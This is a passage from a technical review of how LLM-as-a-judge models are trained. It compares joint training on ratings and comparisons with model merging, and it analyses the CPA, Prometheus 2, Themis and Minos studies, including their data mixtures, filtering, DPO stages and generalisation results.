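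The judge, Qwen3-8B, generated most of its own training rationales. DeepSeek-R1 supplied one only when Qwen3-8B could not reach the correct verdict. Zangooei and colleagues trained each version separately for each of six criteria and tested it only on ratings. The scores are macro-F1 percentages, and the merged column uses the best of three merging weights for each criterion.

| Criterion | Untrained | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Merged | Joint (CPA) |
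|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as AI-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Safety leakage | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool parameters | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

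Joint training was best on all six criteria. Training on comparisons alone raised the average by only 1.4 points, so learning to pick the better answer did not teach the judge where to set the cutoff. Merging was worse on average than training on ratings alone, though it was better on two criteria. Its average rose with the rating judge's weight, from 81.3 at 25% to 83.4 at 50% and 86.6 at 75%.

### How much of the gain comes from comparing

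The joint judge took nearly twice as many training steps as the judge trained on ratings alone, because every judge was trained for four passes through its data and the joint sets were larger. Depending on the criterion, the rating sets had 792 to 1,400 examples and the joint sets had 1,538 to 2,684.

The joint judge also saw answers that the rating judge never saw, so some of its 2.5-point gain over ratings alone could come from the new answers. An obvious control would give the rating judge each second answer as another rating item with the opposite label. Both judges would then see the same answers, and only the joint judge would see them in comparison format. Zangooei and colleagues did not run this control, although they cite earlier work in which classifiers learned from minimally edited examples without any comparison format.

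This objection does not apply to the result against merging, because the two merged judges' combined training data was the same as the joint judge's. The 3.8-point gap is therefore better evidence about how to combine ratings and comparisons.

Each version was trained only once, and the paper's error bars show variation across repeated tests of the same trained judge. Small gaps, such as the one-point gap on safety leakage, could change with another training run.

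The correctness scores may also be too high. Zangooei and colleagues split the data by item, so the same question could appear in both the training and test sets with different answers. A second answer written for training could then resemble an answer in the test set, which would help the joint judge in particular. Without the correctness scores, the average gain over ratings alone is still 2.4 points.

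The judges' training had no DPO stage. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that each CPA pair could serve directly as a DPO pair, with the answer that meets the criterion as the preferred one. But that would train a model to write better answers rather than to judge them better.

### Why joint training and merging can land in different places

Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference through the curvature of the two losses. Near its minimum, a loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. Moving a distance d from the bottom raises the loss by ½ × curvature × d², so when the curvature is high, even a small move raises the loss substantially.

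Let θᵣ be the model weights that minimise the rating loss and θ꜀ the weights that minimise the comparison loss. Let Hᵣ and H꜀ be the curvatures of the two losses, which are matrices because a model has many weights. If w is the share of ratings in the training set, joint training ends at a curvature-weighted average:

θ_joint = [w Hᵣ + (1 − w) H꜀]⁻¹ × [w Hᵣ θᵣ + (1 − w) H꜀ θ꜀]

Merging ignores the curvatures and uses one number, λ, for the rating judge's share:

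θ_merge = λ θᵣ + (1 − λ) θ꜀

Suppose there is only one weight. The rating loss is lowest at 0 and has a curvature of 9, while the comparison loss is lowest at 1 and has a curvature of 1. With equal shares, joint training ends at

(0.5 × 9 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 1) / (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1

Merging with equal weights gives 0.5. Joint training leaves the rating loss ½ × 9 × 0.1² = 0.045 above its minimum, while merging leaves it ½ × 9 × 0.5² = 1.125 above, 25 times as much. Joint training stays close to the rating optimum because the comparison loss hardly changes in this direction.

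In this example, a merge with λ = 0.9 would also end at 0.1, so a better merging weight removes the difference. A judge trained only on ratings would end at 0, which is better still, so the example gives no reason to add comparisons.

A second weight shows why comparison data might help. Suppose its best value for rating is 0, but the rating data constrain it only weakly. The rating loss has a curvature of 1 in this direction, and because the training set is small, its minimum falls at 1 instead of 0. The comparison loss has a curvature of 9 and its minimum is correctly at 0. Joint training again ends at 0.1. The table gives the true excess rating loss summed over both weights.

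| Method | First weight | Second weight | Excess rating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Equal merge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Best merge (λ = 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Joint, equal shares | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The first weight should stay near the rating judge's value, and the second should move to the comparison judge's value. No single λ can do both, but joint training can. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and with other curvatures the advantage of joint training could be small.

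### Which steps have a proof

The formula for joint training is proved for an approximation that replaces each loss with a quadratic function around the starting model. The approximation ignores the limits of LoRA, which the experiments use to train a small set of added weights. Under the same approximation, Zangooei and colleagues prove that joint training and merging give the same model when the two curvatures are equal and λ = w.

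They also prove that, for a model whose predictions change linearly with its weights, some merge beats training on ratings alone unless the two judges make perfectly correlated errors or limited data cause no error. Their own results are compatible with this. The best merge they tested lost to ratings alone on four criteria, but a merge with a weight above 75% might have won.

The claim that CPA's data favour joint training is a conjecture that depends on two conditions. The comparison loss should be near its minimum at the best weights for rating, so that it does not move the judge away from those weights. It should also be sharply curved in the weight directions that affect the judge's decision on whether an answer meets the criterion.

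The first condition is plausible because a judge that correctly labels one answer "Yes" and the other "No" can also pick the better one. The second condition holds only if the two answers differ solely in whether they meet the criterion. In the paper's example, the original answer gives advice on pickpocketing, while the other refuses and offers to discuss personal safety instead, so they differ in tone, content and length as well as in safety. Zangooei and colleagues did not measure the curvatures, so the scores are consistent with the conjecture but do not show that it explains them.

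### Does this explain Prometheus 2?

According to Zangooei and colleagues, merging outperformed joint training in Prometheus 2 because the ratings and comparisons came from separate collections. Judges trained separately on each would then make different errors, which averaging reduces, and their best weights would lie far apart, which hurts joint training. In CPA, ratings and comparisons come from the same source, so averaging helps less.

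In Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues built every comparison from answers in the rating set, with the same instructions and criteria. Only the rationales were new. A common source for ratings and comparisons therefore can't be what distinguishes CPA from Prometheus 2.

The best merging weight in Prometheus 2 is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. The theory gives this formula for ratings:

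best λ = (1 + κ) / (1 + 2κ)

Here κ is large when limited data cause large, unrelated errors in the two judges, and small when the judges' best weights are far apart. The formula gives λ = 0.67 for κ = 1 and λ = 0.55 for κ = 4.5. The best λ on the rating tests was 0.5, which implies an even larger κ. That would be surprising with 100,000 ratings, especially if the judges' best weights were far apart. But the formula describes loss on data like the training data, and the tests came from other sources.

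The experiment with different random seeds is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the two merged judges learned from the same items. They probably shared many errors, so under the theory, averaging them would help little. A stronger test would merge two rating judges trained on different ratings.

The remaining differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The paired answers in Prometheus 2 came from different score levels and could differ in many respects, while CPA tries to make its pairs differ in only one. Prometheus 2's rating prompt describes what each score means but its comparison prompt does not, while CPA's prompts differ only by the added answer. Prometheus 2 is also one judge for 1,000 criteria, whereas CPA trains a separate judge for each criterion. The cleanest way to find out which difference matters would be to keep Prometheus 2's ratings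 and replace its comparisons with CPA-style pairs.

For a team that needs only yes/no ratings on a fixed criterion, CPA is the more relevant study, and joint training is probably the better choice. Neither study is conclusive for a general judge that must handle both ratings and comparisons. Merging takes little extra work once a team has trained the two separate judges.

### How many comparisons to include

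Outside these two studies, there is some evidence that a moderate amount of either item type can help with the other. *JudgeMoE* (2026) describes a system that learns to combine several judges' outputs. Adding a comparison loss with a moderate weight improved the system's accuracy on comparisons without harming its scores, while training on comparisons alone worked poorly. The system does not fine-tune the judges themselves, so this evidence is indirect.

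Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, added 80,000 ratings of translations to the training data of a multilingual judge. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge scored 67.5% on MM-Eval, a multilingual comparison test, compared with 64.6% for a judge trained from the same model without those ratings. Accuracy on two other comparison tests hardly changed, but the correlation with human rankings of literary translations rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Most of the benefit was therefore in translation, the task that the new ratings covered.

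In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of proportions. They varied the share of "reward data", comparisons with a verdict but no rationale. JudgerBench, the team's own test, includes human votes but also checks whether a judge can follow the formats required by several existing benchmarks.

| Share of reward data | JudgerBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
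| 25% | 0.633 | 0.810 |
| 33% | 0.646 | 0.812 |
| 50% | 0.665 | 0.823 |
| 66% | 0.697 | 0.831 |
| 75% | 0.612 | 0.833 |
| 83% | 0.438 | 0.834 |

A team that looked only at RewardBench would have chosen a share of 83%, at which the JudgerBench score had collapsed. A judge can still choose between two responses, as RewardBench requires, after losing the ability to write critiques or follow other formats. Cao and colleagues recommend a share between 50 and 70%.

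That range isn't a general rule for mixing ratings and comparisons, because the reward data differ from the rest both in item type and in having no rationales. The missing rationales probably caused most of the harm. Cao and colleagues report that judges trained on too much reward data give simplistic outputs, much like a reward model that only returns a score.

The best share of items without rationales also varies between models. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports tests with shares from 30 to 70%. An 8-billion-parameter judge did best at 40%, while a 20-billion-parameter judge did best at 30% or 60–70% and worse in between. The dip in the middle has no obvious explanation, so some of this may be variation between training runs.

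### General chat data

Training only on judgments can make a model worse at other tasks, including following instructions, which a judge must do when a user supplies a new rubric or output format. Some teams therefore add ordinary chat data to the supervised stage. RISE-Judge, for example, used four parts judge data to one part general data.

Cao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without general data. Adding the data raised the average on four general chat benchmarks from 0.490 to 0.528 and the average on the two judge tests from 0.693 to 0.697. The gain of 0.004 on the judge tests is too small to support their conclusion that general data also improve judging. *CompassJudger-2* reports a similar ablation for the successor model, in which general data mainly preserved general ability and had minimal effect on judging.

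The 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-2, which was also trained on general data, kept most of the general skills of its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its score rose from 73.2 to 74.5 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and fell from 55.4 to 52.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

The smaller RISE-Judge scored only 44.2 on IFEval despite training on general data, 29 points below the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B. RISE-Judge started from the pretrained-only version and may never have learned to follow instructions as well, so the gap doesn't show that judge training erased that ability. Teams that start from a pretrained-only model need general data to teach these skills, while those that start from an instruct model have more to preserve.

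### Balancing topics and verdicts

*Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Themis, a 14-billion-parameter judge built by a group from East China Normal University and Alibaba Cloud. Its supervised data contain 6,404 ratings and 3,803 comparisons, with judgments written by GPT-4. Each comparison appears twice, once in each order of the two responses, which brings the total to 14,010 examples.

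The group divided the data into ten kinds of task, such as translation, programming and creative writing, and trained a judge on 800 examples from each. All ten judges beat the starting model overall, but the judges trained on translation and programming each got worse at judging that kind of task. Data from informative and professional writing helped with every kind of task. So adding more data of the kind a judge will see in use is not always best, at least when another model wrote the judgments.

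Hu and colleagues then grouped the tasks and varied the proportions of the groups, keeping the total at 800 examples. Their overall score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for the best observed result on each measure. The best mixture scored 0.396, almost the same as the 0.401 from all 14,010 examples, but one change in the proportions cut the score from about 0.4 to 0.2. They found such effects unpredictable and needed many trials to find a good mixture. Because the best mixture was picked from so many, its score was probably partly due to luck.

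Choosing examples by difficulty was more predictable. For each example, they divided the model's loss on the judgment with the prompt by its loss without the prompt. A high ratio means that the prompt does little to help the model produce the judgment. They removed the most extreme cases and took the examples with the highest remaining ratios. Trained on 3,200 of these, the judge scored 0.410, slightly higher than with the full set.

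The clearest practical advice from the Themis team is to check the distribution of verdicts in the training data. In an early version of Themis trained only on ratings, about 56% of the examples had a score of 4, and the judge gave far too many 4s. Removing some of the examples scored 4 lowered its average error from 1.07 to 0.91 points on the five-point scale, close to GPT-4's 0.87. The team later balanced the comparison verdicts as well.

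Hu and colleagues also varied the prompts by rewording the criteria, leaving some out and converting scores to other scales, such as 0–1 and 1–10. They did this because users wanted to write their own rubrics, but it also lowered the average error on the two original tests, from 0.699 to 0.684 on one and from 0.703 to 0.676 on the other. Their explanation is that a judge trained on one fixed prompt memorises more and generalises less.

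## Mixed supervised data followed by DPO in one multimodal evaluator

Prometheus 2 and CPA both tested ways of combining ratings with comparisons, but neither used DPO. A later DPO stage could add to the benefit of a better supervised mix or make the mix irrelevant. Testing this would require training one judge with comparison items and another without them, then putting both through the same DPO stage.

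Minos, an evaluator of images and text, comes closest to this test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minos*, describe a judge that reads an output, writes a rationale and gives a score from 1 to 5. It covers image-to-text tasks, such as captions and answers to questions about a picture, and text-to-image tasks, where a model draws what a prompt describes. The work exists in two versions that differ in important ways:

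| | June 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Supervised data | 57,000 ratings, with or without comparisons | 57,600 ratings |
| Tests | 14 image-to-text, 1 text-to-image | 14 image-to-text, 2 text-to-image |

Some earlier multimodal evaluators, including LLaVA-Critic and UnifiedReward, used only SFT. LLaVA-Critic learned from about 73,000 ratings and 40,000 comparisons labelled by GPT models. UnifiedReward extended the approach to judging generated images as well as text about images.

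### The ratings and the two filters

Both versions of Minos begin with about 124,000 rating items. People had already scored the outputs in 48,000 of them, which come from existing datasets of captions, visual questions and generated images. Only GPT-4o scored the rest, and it also wrote the rationales. It wrote ten judgments of each item so the team could choose among them.

The 2025 version describes two filters. The first uses human scores to select among GPT-4o's judgments of the same items, and leaves 102,000 items. The second evens out the distribution of scores, and 57,000 items remain after both. In the 2026 set, 37% of the items have human scores and 19% are text-to-image.

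The 14 image-to-text tests come from the rating set of *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), a benchmark that also has sets for comparing and ranking. All Minos scores below are Pearson correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100. The overall average weights each test equally.

### Comparing judgments instead of answers

In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues built the comparison items from the preference pairs they had made for DPO, reasoning that such a pair is itself a form of pairwise evaluation. Each item contains two judgments of one output, rather than the usual two answers to one question, and the model has to pick the better judgment. In the Moon example, the model would be given one judgment that scores answer B a 2 and another that scores it a 4, and it should pick the first.

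The supervised stage therefore introduces the model to the same kind of contrast that DPO will use later. Zhang and colleagues trained the judge with and without these items, then applied DPO to both:

| Supervised data | Stage | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | All 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | SFT | 33.5 | 56.8 | 35.1 |
| Ratings | SFT, then DPO | 33.6 | 56.3 | 35.1 |
| Ratings and comparisons | SFT | 34.7 | 55.6 | 36.1 |
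| Ratings and comparisons | SFT, then DPO | 35.5 | 57.9 | 37.0 |

Adding comparisons to the ratings raised the average by 1.0 point before DPO and by 1.9 points after it. DPO added nothing to the judge trained on ratings alone, but it added 0.9 points to the judge trained on the mix. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using preference pairs in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO works better than using them in DPO alone.

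The individual test results support part of this. Among the judges whose training ended with DPO, the one trained on the mixed data did better on 11 of the 15 tests. If we treat the tests as a sample of possible tests, a 95% interval for its average lead is 0.5 to 3.4 points, so the mix probably helped.

The evidence that the mix makes DPO more effective is much weaker. DPO's average gain was 0.9 after mixed training and zero after training on ratings, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 3.0. The result also depends heavily on one test, DiffusionDB, whose items concern AI-generated images. On that test, DPO raised the score by 13.9 points after mixed training and by 12.0 points after training on ratings. Without it, DPO's average gain after mixed training is zero.

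The experiment also doesn't show why the mix helped. The mixed judge had more training data, and no version was trained on the same number of extra ratings instead. The benefit could come from the comparison format, from additional examples of good and bad judgments, or from longer training. The experiment didn't include ordinary comparisons of two answers, so it doesn't show that those would help.

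The 2026 version uses ratings in its supervised stage. DPO then raised the average from 40.9 to 42.3, so DPO can evidently improve a judge's average without comparison items in the supervised stage. However, the two versions start from different models, and a stronger model might need less preparation.

### How to make and weight the pairs

Four of the seven people who developed Minos had earlier worked on a text-only judge called Themis, which is unrelated to the Alibaba judge of the same name. In *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) turned repeated judgments into DPO pairs. They had GPT-4 judge each item ten times and took the most frequent score as the "consistent rating". In each pair, the preferred judgment had that score and the rejected judgment had a different one.

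Suppose GPT-4 judges answer B in the Moon example ten times, giving it a 2 six times, a 3 three times and a 4 once. The preferred judgment would have a score of 2, and the rejected one could have a 3 or a 4. When Hu and colleagues selected 10,000 pairs for training, they favoured those with the largest score gaps because they considered those preferences more reliable. A stricter method is to require a minimum gap. With a minimum of two points, only the judgment with the 4 could be rejected.

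Such a threshold removes pairs in which the rejected judgment is defensible, which seems to have helped Trivedi and colleagues' judge. But it also removes the examples that could teach a judge to make fine distinctions. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in general language models and found that difficult pairs can destabilise training with a preference loss but still be useful for a different training objective.

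The source of the gap may matter as well as its size. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a gap in ability between the models that wrote the two outputs from a gap in quality between the outputs. In Themis, GPT-4 wrote both judgments, so there is no gap in ability.

Hu and colleagues also changed the DPO loss so that it takes account of the gap:

rating-guided loss = −log σ(margin − α × score gap)

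With α set to 1, the rating-guided loss at the start of training is 1.31 for a one-point gap and 2.13 for a two-point gap, while the standard loss is 0.69 for every pair. The judge must therefore separate a 2 from a 4 more strongly than a 2 from a 3 to reach the same loss. On six sets of tests, standard DPO raised the judge's average Spearman correlation, which measures agreement on ranking, from 0.508 to 0.528, and the rating-guided loss raised it to 0.542.

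### DPO lowered one average and raised another

The 2026 version of Minos reports two DPO runs after the same supervised stage. One lowered the overall average from 40.9 to 40.1, while the other, used in the final model, raised it to 42.3. For the final model, Zhang and colleagues ran DPO for one pass through the data with β = 0.03 and a learning rate of 0.000002, a fifth of the rate in the supervised stage. DPO took about two hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with ten hours for the supervised stage.

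The averages hide large differences between tests:

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | After SFT | Weaker DPO run | Final DPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 39.6 | 31.1 | 46.1 | 50.7 |
| Other 13 image-to-text tests | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| RichHF-18K (text-to-image) | 38.9 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| GenAI-Bench (text-to-image) | 61.6 | 62.8 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| All 16 tests | 38.4 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 42.3 |

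The final DPO run improved seven tests and made nine worse. About nine-tenths of the rise in the average came from a 19.6-point gain on ScienceQA, which covers answers to science questions. Without ScienceQA, the average rose by only 0.1 points. Both DPO runs lowered the two text-to-image scores, so a team that wanted a judge for generated images would have done better to stop after SFT.

SFT had lowered the ScienceQA score by 8.5 points, so part of the gain from DPO only made up for that loss. The final score is still 11.1 points above the starting model's.

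The test itself also limits how much weight a change of one point can carry. According to *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), the rating set of MLLM-as-a-Judge has 5,717 usable items, each scored by a single person. That is about 400 items per task. The standard error of a correlation r on n items is roughly

standard error = (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

For a correlation of 0.4 on 400 items, this gives 0.042, or 4.2 points on the scale used here. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error to about one point. When two judges are tested on the same items, their errors partly cancel, but a fall of 0.8 points or a rise of 1.4 could still be due to chance. Differences between training runs would add variation, and neither version of Minos reports repeated runs.

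A correlation can also miss faults in the scores themselves. The final Minos gave a 5 to only 4.4% of the outputs that people had scored 5, while it matched 57.9% of human scores of 3 and 50.5% of human scores of 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution about giving full marks. More than half of the benchmark's items have a human score of 4 or 5, so the fault would matter to anyone who wanted to accept only top-rated outputs.

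### When more training data made the judge worse

In the 2026 version, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 38.4 before any judge training. Its average fell to 36.3 after SFT on all 124,000 unfiltered items, but rose to 40.9 when SFT used the 57,600 filtered items instead. Two intermediate versions scored 37.1 and 39.0.

Training on unfiltered data lowered the judge's average score below the starting model's, mostly because its DiffusionDB score dropped from 28.5 to 2.7. Without that test, the average fell by only 0.5 points, well within the error. The evidence that filtering helps is stronger. The judge trained on filtered data beat the one trained on unfiltered data on 14 of the 16 tests, and its average was still 3.5 points higher without DiffusionDB.

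The score may have fallen because GPT-4o wrote the training judgments. On the same 16 tests, GPT-4o averaged 35.9, lower than Qwen3-VL-8B before training. A model trained to imitate a worse judge should get worse, and the trained model's score of 36.3 is close to GPT-4o's.

The 2025 version fits this explanation. Its weaker starting model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, averages about 22 on the 15 tests that both versions share, while GPT-4o averages about 34. SFT on 124,000 unfiltered items raised the 2025 judge's average to 33.6. Largely the same data therefore raised a weak model's average by about 11 points and lowered a strong one's by about two, and both ended near their teacher's level.

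Imitation can't explain everything, since GPT-4o scored 22.2 on DiffusionDB, far above the 2.7 of the judge that learned from it. But the pattern suggests a risk in reusing old evaluation data, because judgments that were good enough to train a model in 2024 may limit a newer one. Human scores let a team discard the teacher's mistakes.

### Whether quality matters more than quantity

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier work collected large amounts of evaluation data and neglected its quality. The comparison between 124,000 unfiltered items and 57,600 filtered ones does not isolate quality, because the sets also differ in size and in their distribution of scores. The 2025 version comes closer to varying these separately. All the judges below had SFT on ratings and no DPO:

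| Training data | Items | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | All 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 124,000 | 32.3 | 52.4 | 33.6 |
| Human selection only | 102,000 | 32.2 | 55.3 | 33.7 |
| Score balancing only | 57,000 | 33.4 | 50.2 | 34.5 |
| Both filters | 57,000 | 33.5 | 56.8 | 35.1 |
| Both filters, image-to-text items only | 47,000 | 33.4 | 52.1 | 34.6 |
| Both filters, a sample of image-to-text items | 10,000 | 30.8 | 50.4 | 32.1 |
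| Both filters, text-to-image items only | 10,000 | 19.5 | 52.7 | 21.7 |

The third and fourth rows use the same number of items, and adding human selection raised the overall average by 0.6 points. About three-quarters of that increase came from a 6.6-point gain on the text-to-image test. The fifth and sixth rows use the same filters, and going from 10,000 to 47,000 items raised the average by 2.5 points. In this experiment, adding more data of the same quality raised the average more than improving selection at the same size did.

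This suggests that a team should filter its data and then keep as much as possible of what remains. Filtering still matters because 57,000 filtered items gave better results than the full, unfiltered set of 124,000.

The table also shows that combining the two kinds of task improved text-to-image scores more than image-to-text scores. Adding 47,000 image-to-text items to the 10,000 text-to-image items raised the text-to-image score from 52.7 to 56.8, though some of that gain could come from the larger amount of training. Adding text-to-image items to the image-to-text set barely changed the image-to-text score.

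Themis provides a cleaner test of quality against quantity. Hu and colleagues began with about half a million ratings of text from 58 datasets. They favoured items on which GPT-4's ten scores agreed with one another and with the human score, and they used another prompt to check the rationales. They also balanced the data by task, criterion and score. The result was a set of about 67,000 examples, which they compared with random samples of the original data:

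| Supervised data | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 67,000 unfiltered | 0.476 |
| Half of the unfiltered data | 0.478 |
| All of the unfiltered data | 0.493 |
| 67,000 selected | 0.508 |

Using roughly seven times as much unfiltered data raised the correlation by 0.017, while selecting better data at the same size raised it by 0.032. This comparison assumes that the unfiltered versions had no DPO stage, as the description of the experiment suggests. If they did have one, they should be compared with the full judge's 0.542, which would make the gain from selection larger. "Quality" here includes both balance and accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

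### Other tests with DPO held fixed

Few other studies vary the supervised data and then apply the same DPO stage. RISE-Judge's grid of 12 versions changes how much supervised data the judge receives, not what kinds of item it contains. *CompassJudger-2* comes close, but it tests the data and the loss separately, so it doesn't show whether the best supervised mix depends on the loss. Removing judgments that the team had generated by sampling and filtering made judging significantly worse, mainly because the judge became less consistent. The team also compared several losses that use rewards for correct verdicts, including DPO. A margin loss did best on three of four datasets and improved the average by 2.21% over training without such a loss.

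*Fixing It in Post* (2025) does hold DPO fixed, but for general chat models. The study fine-tuned Llama models on three instruction mixtures, Tulu, SmolTalk and the team's own TuluTalk, and then applied DPO to each. TuluTalk performed best both after SFT and after DPO. Similarly, the Minos judge trained on ratings and comparisons had the highest overall average before and after DPO.

DPO could still change the ranking of the supervised mixes for a particular skill. On the text-to-image test in the 2025 version of Minos, the judge trained on ratings alone led by 1.2 points after SFT, but the judge trained on the mix led by 1.6 points after DPO. A team that used that test to choose its supervised data before running DPO would have picked ratings alone, which scored lower after DPO.

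## Whether trained judges are more accurate than their starting models

Most papers on trained judges report a gain over the starting model. Exceptions include Atla's 70-billion-parameter judge and the version of Minos trained on unfiltered data. The table shows some typical gains, starting with the test closest to the training data.

| Judge | Test | Starting model | Trained judge | Gain | How close the test is to the training data |
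|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPA, 8B | Six yes/no criteria (macro-F1) | 74.5 | 90.4 | 15.9 | Very close: other items from the same datasets |
| SFR-Judge-8B | Seven comparison tests (accuracy) | 71.3 | 80.9 | 9.6 | Mixed: some tests resemble the training data, others don't |
| FairJudge-8B | PandaLM (agreement) | 69.63 | 76.83 | 7.2 | Different dataset, similar comparisons |
| FairJudge-8B | RewardBench (agreement) | 82.08 | 84.79 | 2.7 | Different dataset and a wider range of tasks |

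The gains get smaller down the table, but this pattern is only suggestive because the models and measures differ. *FairJudge* tests one judge on several benchmarks, so its gains can be compared more directly. The judge's training data come from records in the style of JudgeLM, an earlier judge, yet it gained 5.0 points on the JudgeLM test, less than on PandaLM. It gained least on the tests least like those records, with 2.7 points on RewardBench and 2.3 on a set of image tasks.

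SFR-Judge's average covers a similar range of tests. SFR-Judge-8B scored 94.4% on PreferenceBench, compared with 78.6% for GPT-4o. PreferenceBench comes from the Prometheus 2 project, and Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge on data similar to that project's. On LFQA, which uses long answers, GPT-4o scored 76.5% and SFR-Judge-8B scored 68.9%.

### Four early judges on one another's tests

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) ran each of four published judges on the others' test sets. The first three columns give percentage agreement with the reference verdicts on comparisons, and the last gives the correlation with reference ratings.

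| Judge | Trained on | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Comparisons | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | Comparisons | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | Both | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | Ratings | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

On its own test, Prometheus beat GPT-4, but it failed when asked to choose between two answers. When it instead rated each answer separately and the scores were compared, its agreement on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%, still far below the other judges' agreement.

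Judges did better on a new dataset when the type of item stayed the same. JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat both. Auto-J was also the only one of the four judges trained on both ratings and comparisons, and the only one that did reasonably well on both. This gives some support for mixing the two in SFT, although the judges also differed in size, starting model and data.

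LLMBar's adversarial sets pair a correct answer with a wrong one that looks more polished. The four judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. On questions about hallucination, Auto-J scored between 53.1% and 63.1%, and GPT-4 scored between 72.0% and 84.5%.

The judges also seemed to ignore parts of their prompts. When Huang and colleagues prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept their original output format. Replacing a general prompt with one about hallucination or toxicity made little difference to Auto-J and Prometheus. But on a safety test, a specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it could still follow some instructions.

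Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's score on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-4's score also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so such a drop alone is not evidence that fine-tuning damaged a model.

### Why Huang and colleagues call them classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a language model on one task with one prompt template turns it into a task-specific classifier that overfits its training data. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data. Two were versions of Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023. One wrote its verdict as text, and the other had a classification layer in place of the text output. The third model was DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller than Vicuna-7B.

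The three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on the JudgeLM test. Their correlations on the Prometheus test were 0.826, 0.846 and 0.835. The language model's ability to write text therefore added almost nothing on these tests. DeBERTa did much worse only on the Auto-J test, probably because many of the test's items were too long for it to read in full.

Huang and colleagues also note that the three models' ratings correlated at 0.954 or more with one another but at no more than 0.630 with GPT-4's. This is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same labels should make similar predictions even if they have learned a sound general standard.

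A more important limit for this question is that the study compares the judges with GPT-4, not with their own starting models. It shows that training did not produce a general evaluator, but not that training made any of these models worse. LLaMA-7B would probably have been a very poor judge without this training.

An earlier version of the paper, by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), also titled *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tests a remedy in which GPT-4 judges the half of the items on which the trained judge is least confident. It estimates confidence from how concentrated the trained judge's token probabilities are, adjusted for the starting model's. Over four comparison tests, JudgeLM averaged 69.7%, GPT-4 78.9%, and the combination 77.5%. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would give about 74.3%, so the confidence estimate helped find items that JudgeLM would get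 wrong.

### What has changed since those judges

All four judges were trained with SFT alone, starting from LLaMA, Vicuna or Llama 2, which were all released in 2023. Many later judges start from stronger models and learn from bad judgments as well as good ones. Some also train on a wider range of tasks.

SFR-Judge-8B differs in all these ways. On the tests used by Wang and colleagues, it beat Auto-J by 15 points on comparisons and 42 points on classification, and its correlation on ratings was 0.31 higher. It beat GPT-4o by 4 points on comparisons and matched it on classification, but its correlation on ratings was 0.07 lower. SFR-Judge's accuracy varied little when Wang and colleagues gave it prompts it had not seen in training. The comparison averages are slightly too high for every model, because on six of the seven tests Wang and colleagues ran both answer orders and reported the better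 run.

The classifier argument was therefore fair for some early judges, but it doesn't apply equally to all trained judges. A team may also want a specialized judge, since one that only checks for hallucinations doesn't need to handle other tasks.

### Testing judges on answers from newer models

A judge can also become outdated when the models it evaluates improve. Singh and colleagues studied this by sorting nine answer-writing models into two groups. The older, weaker group included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, which solved 17–26% of DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style math problems. The newer, stronger group included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 42–50%.

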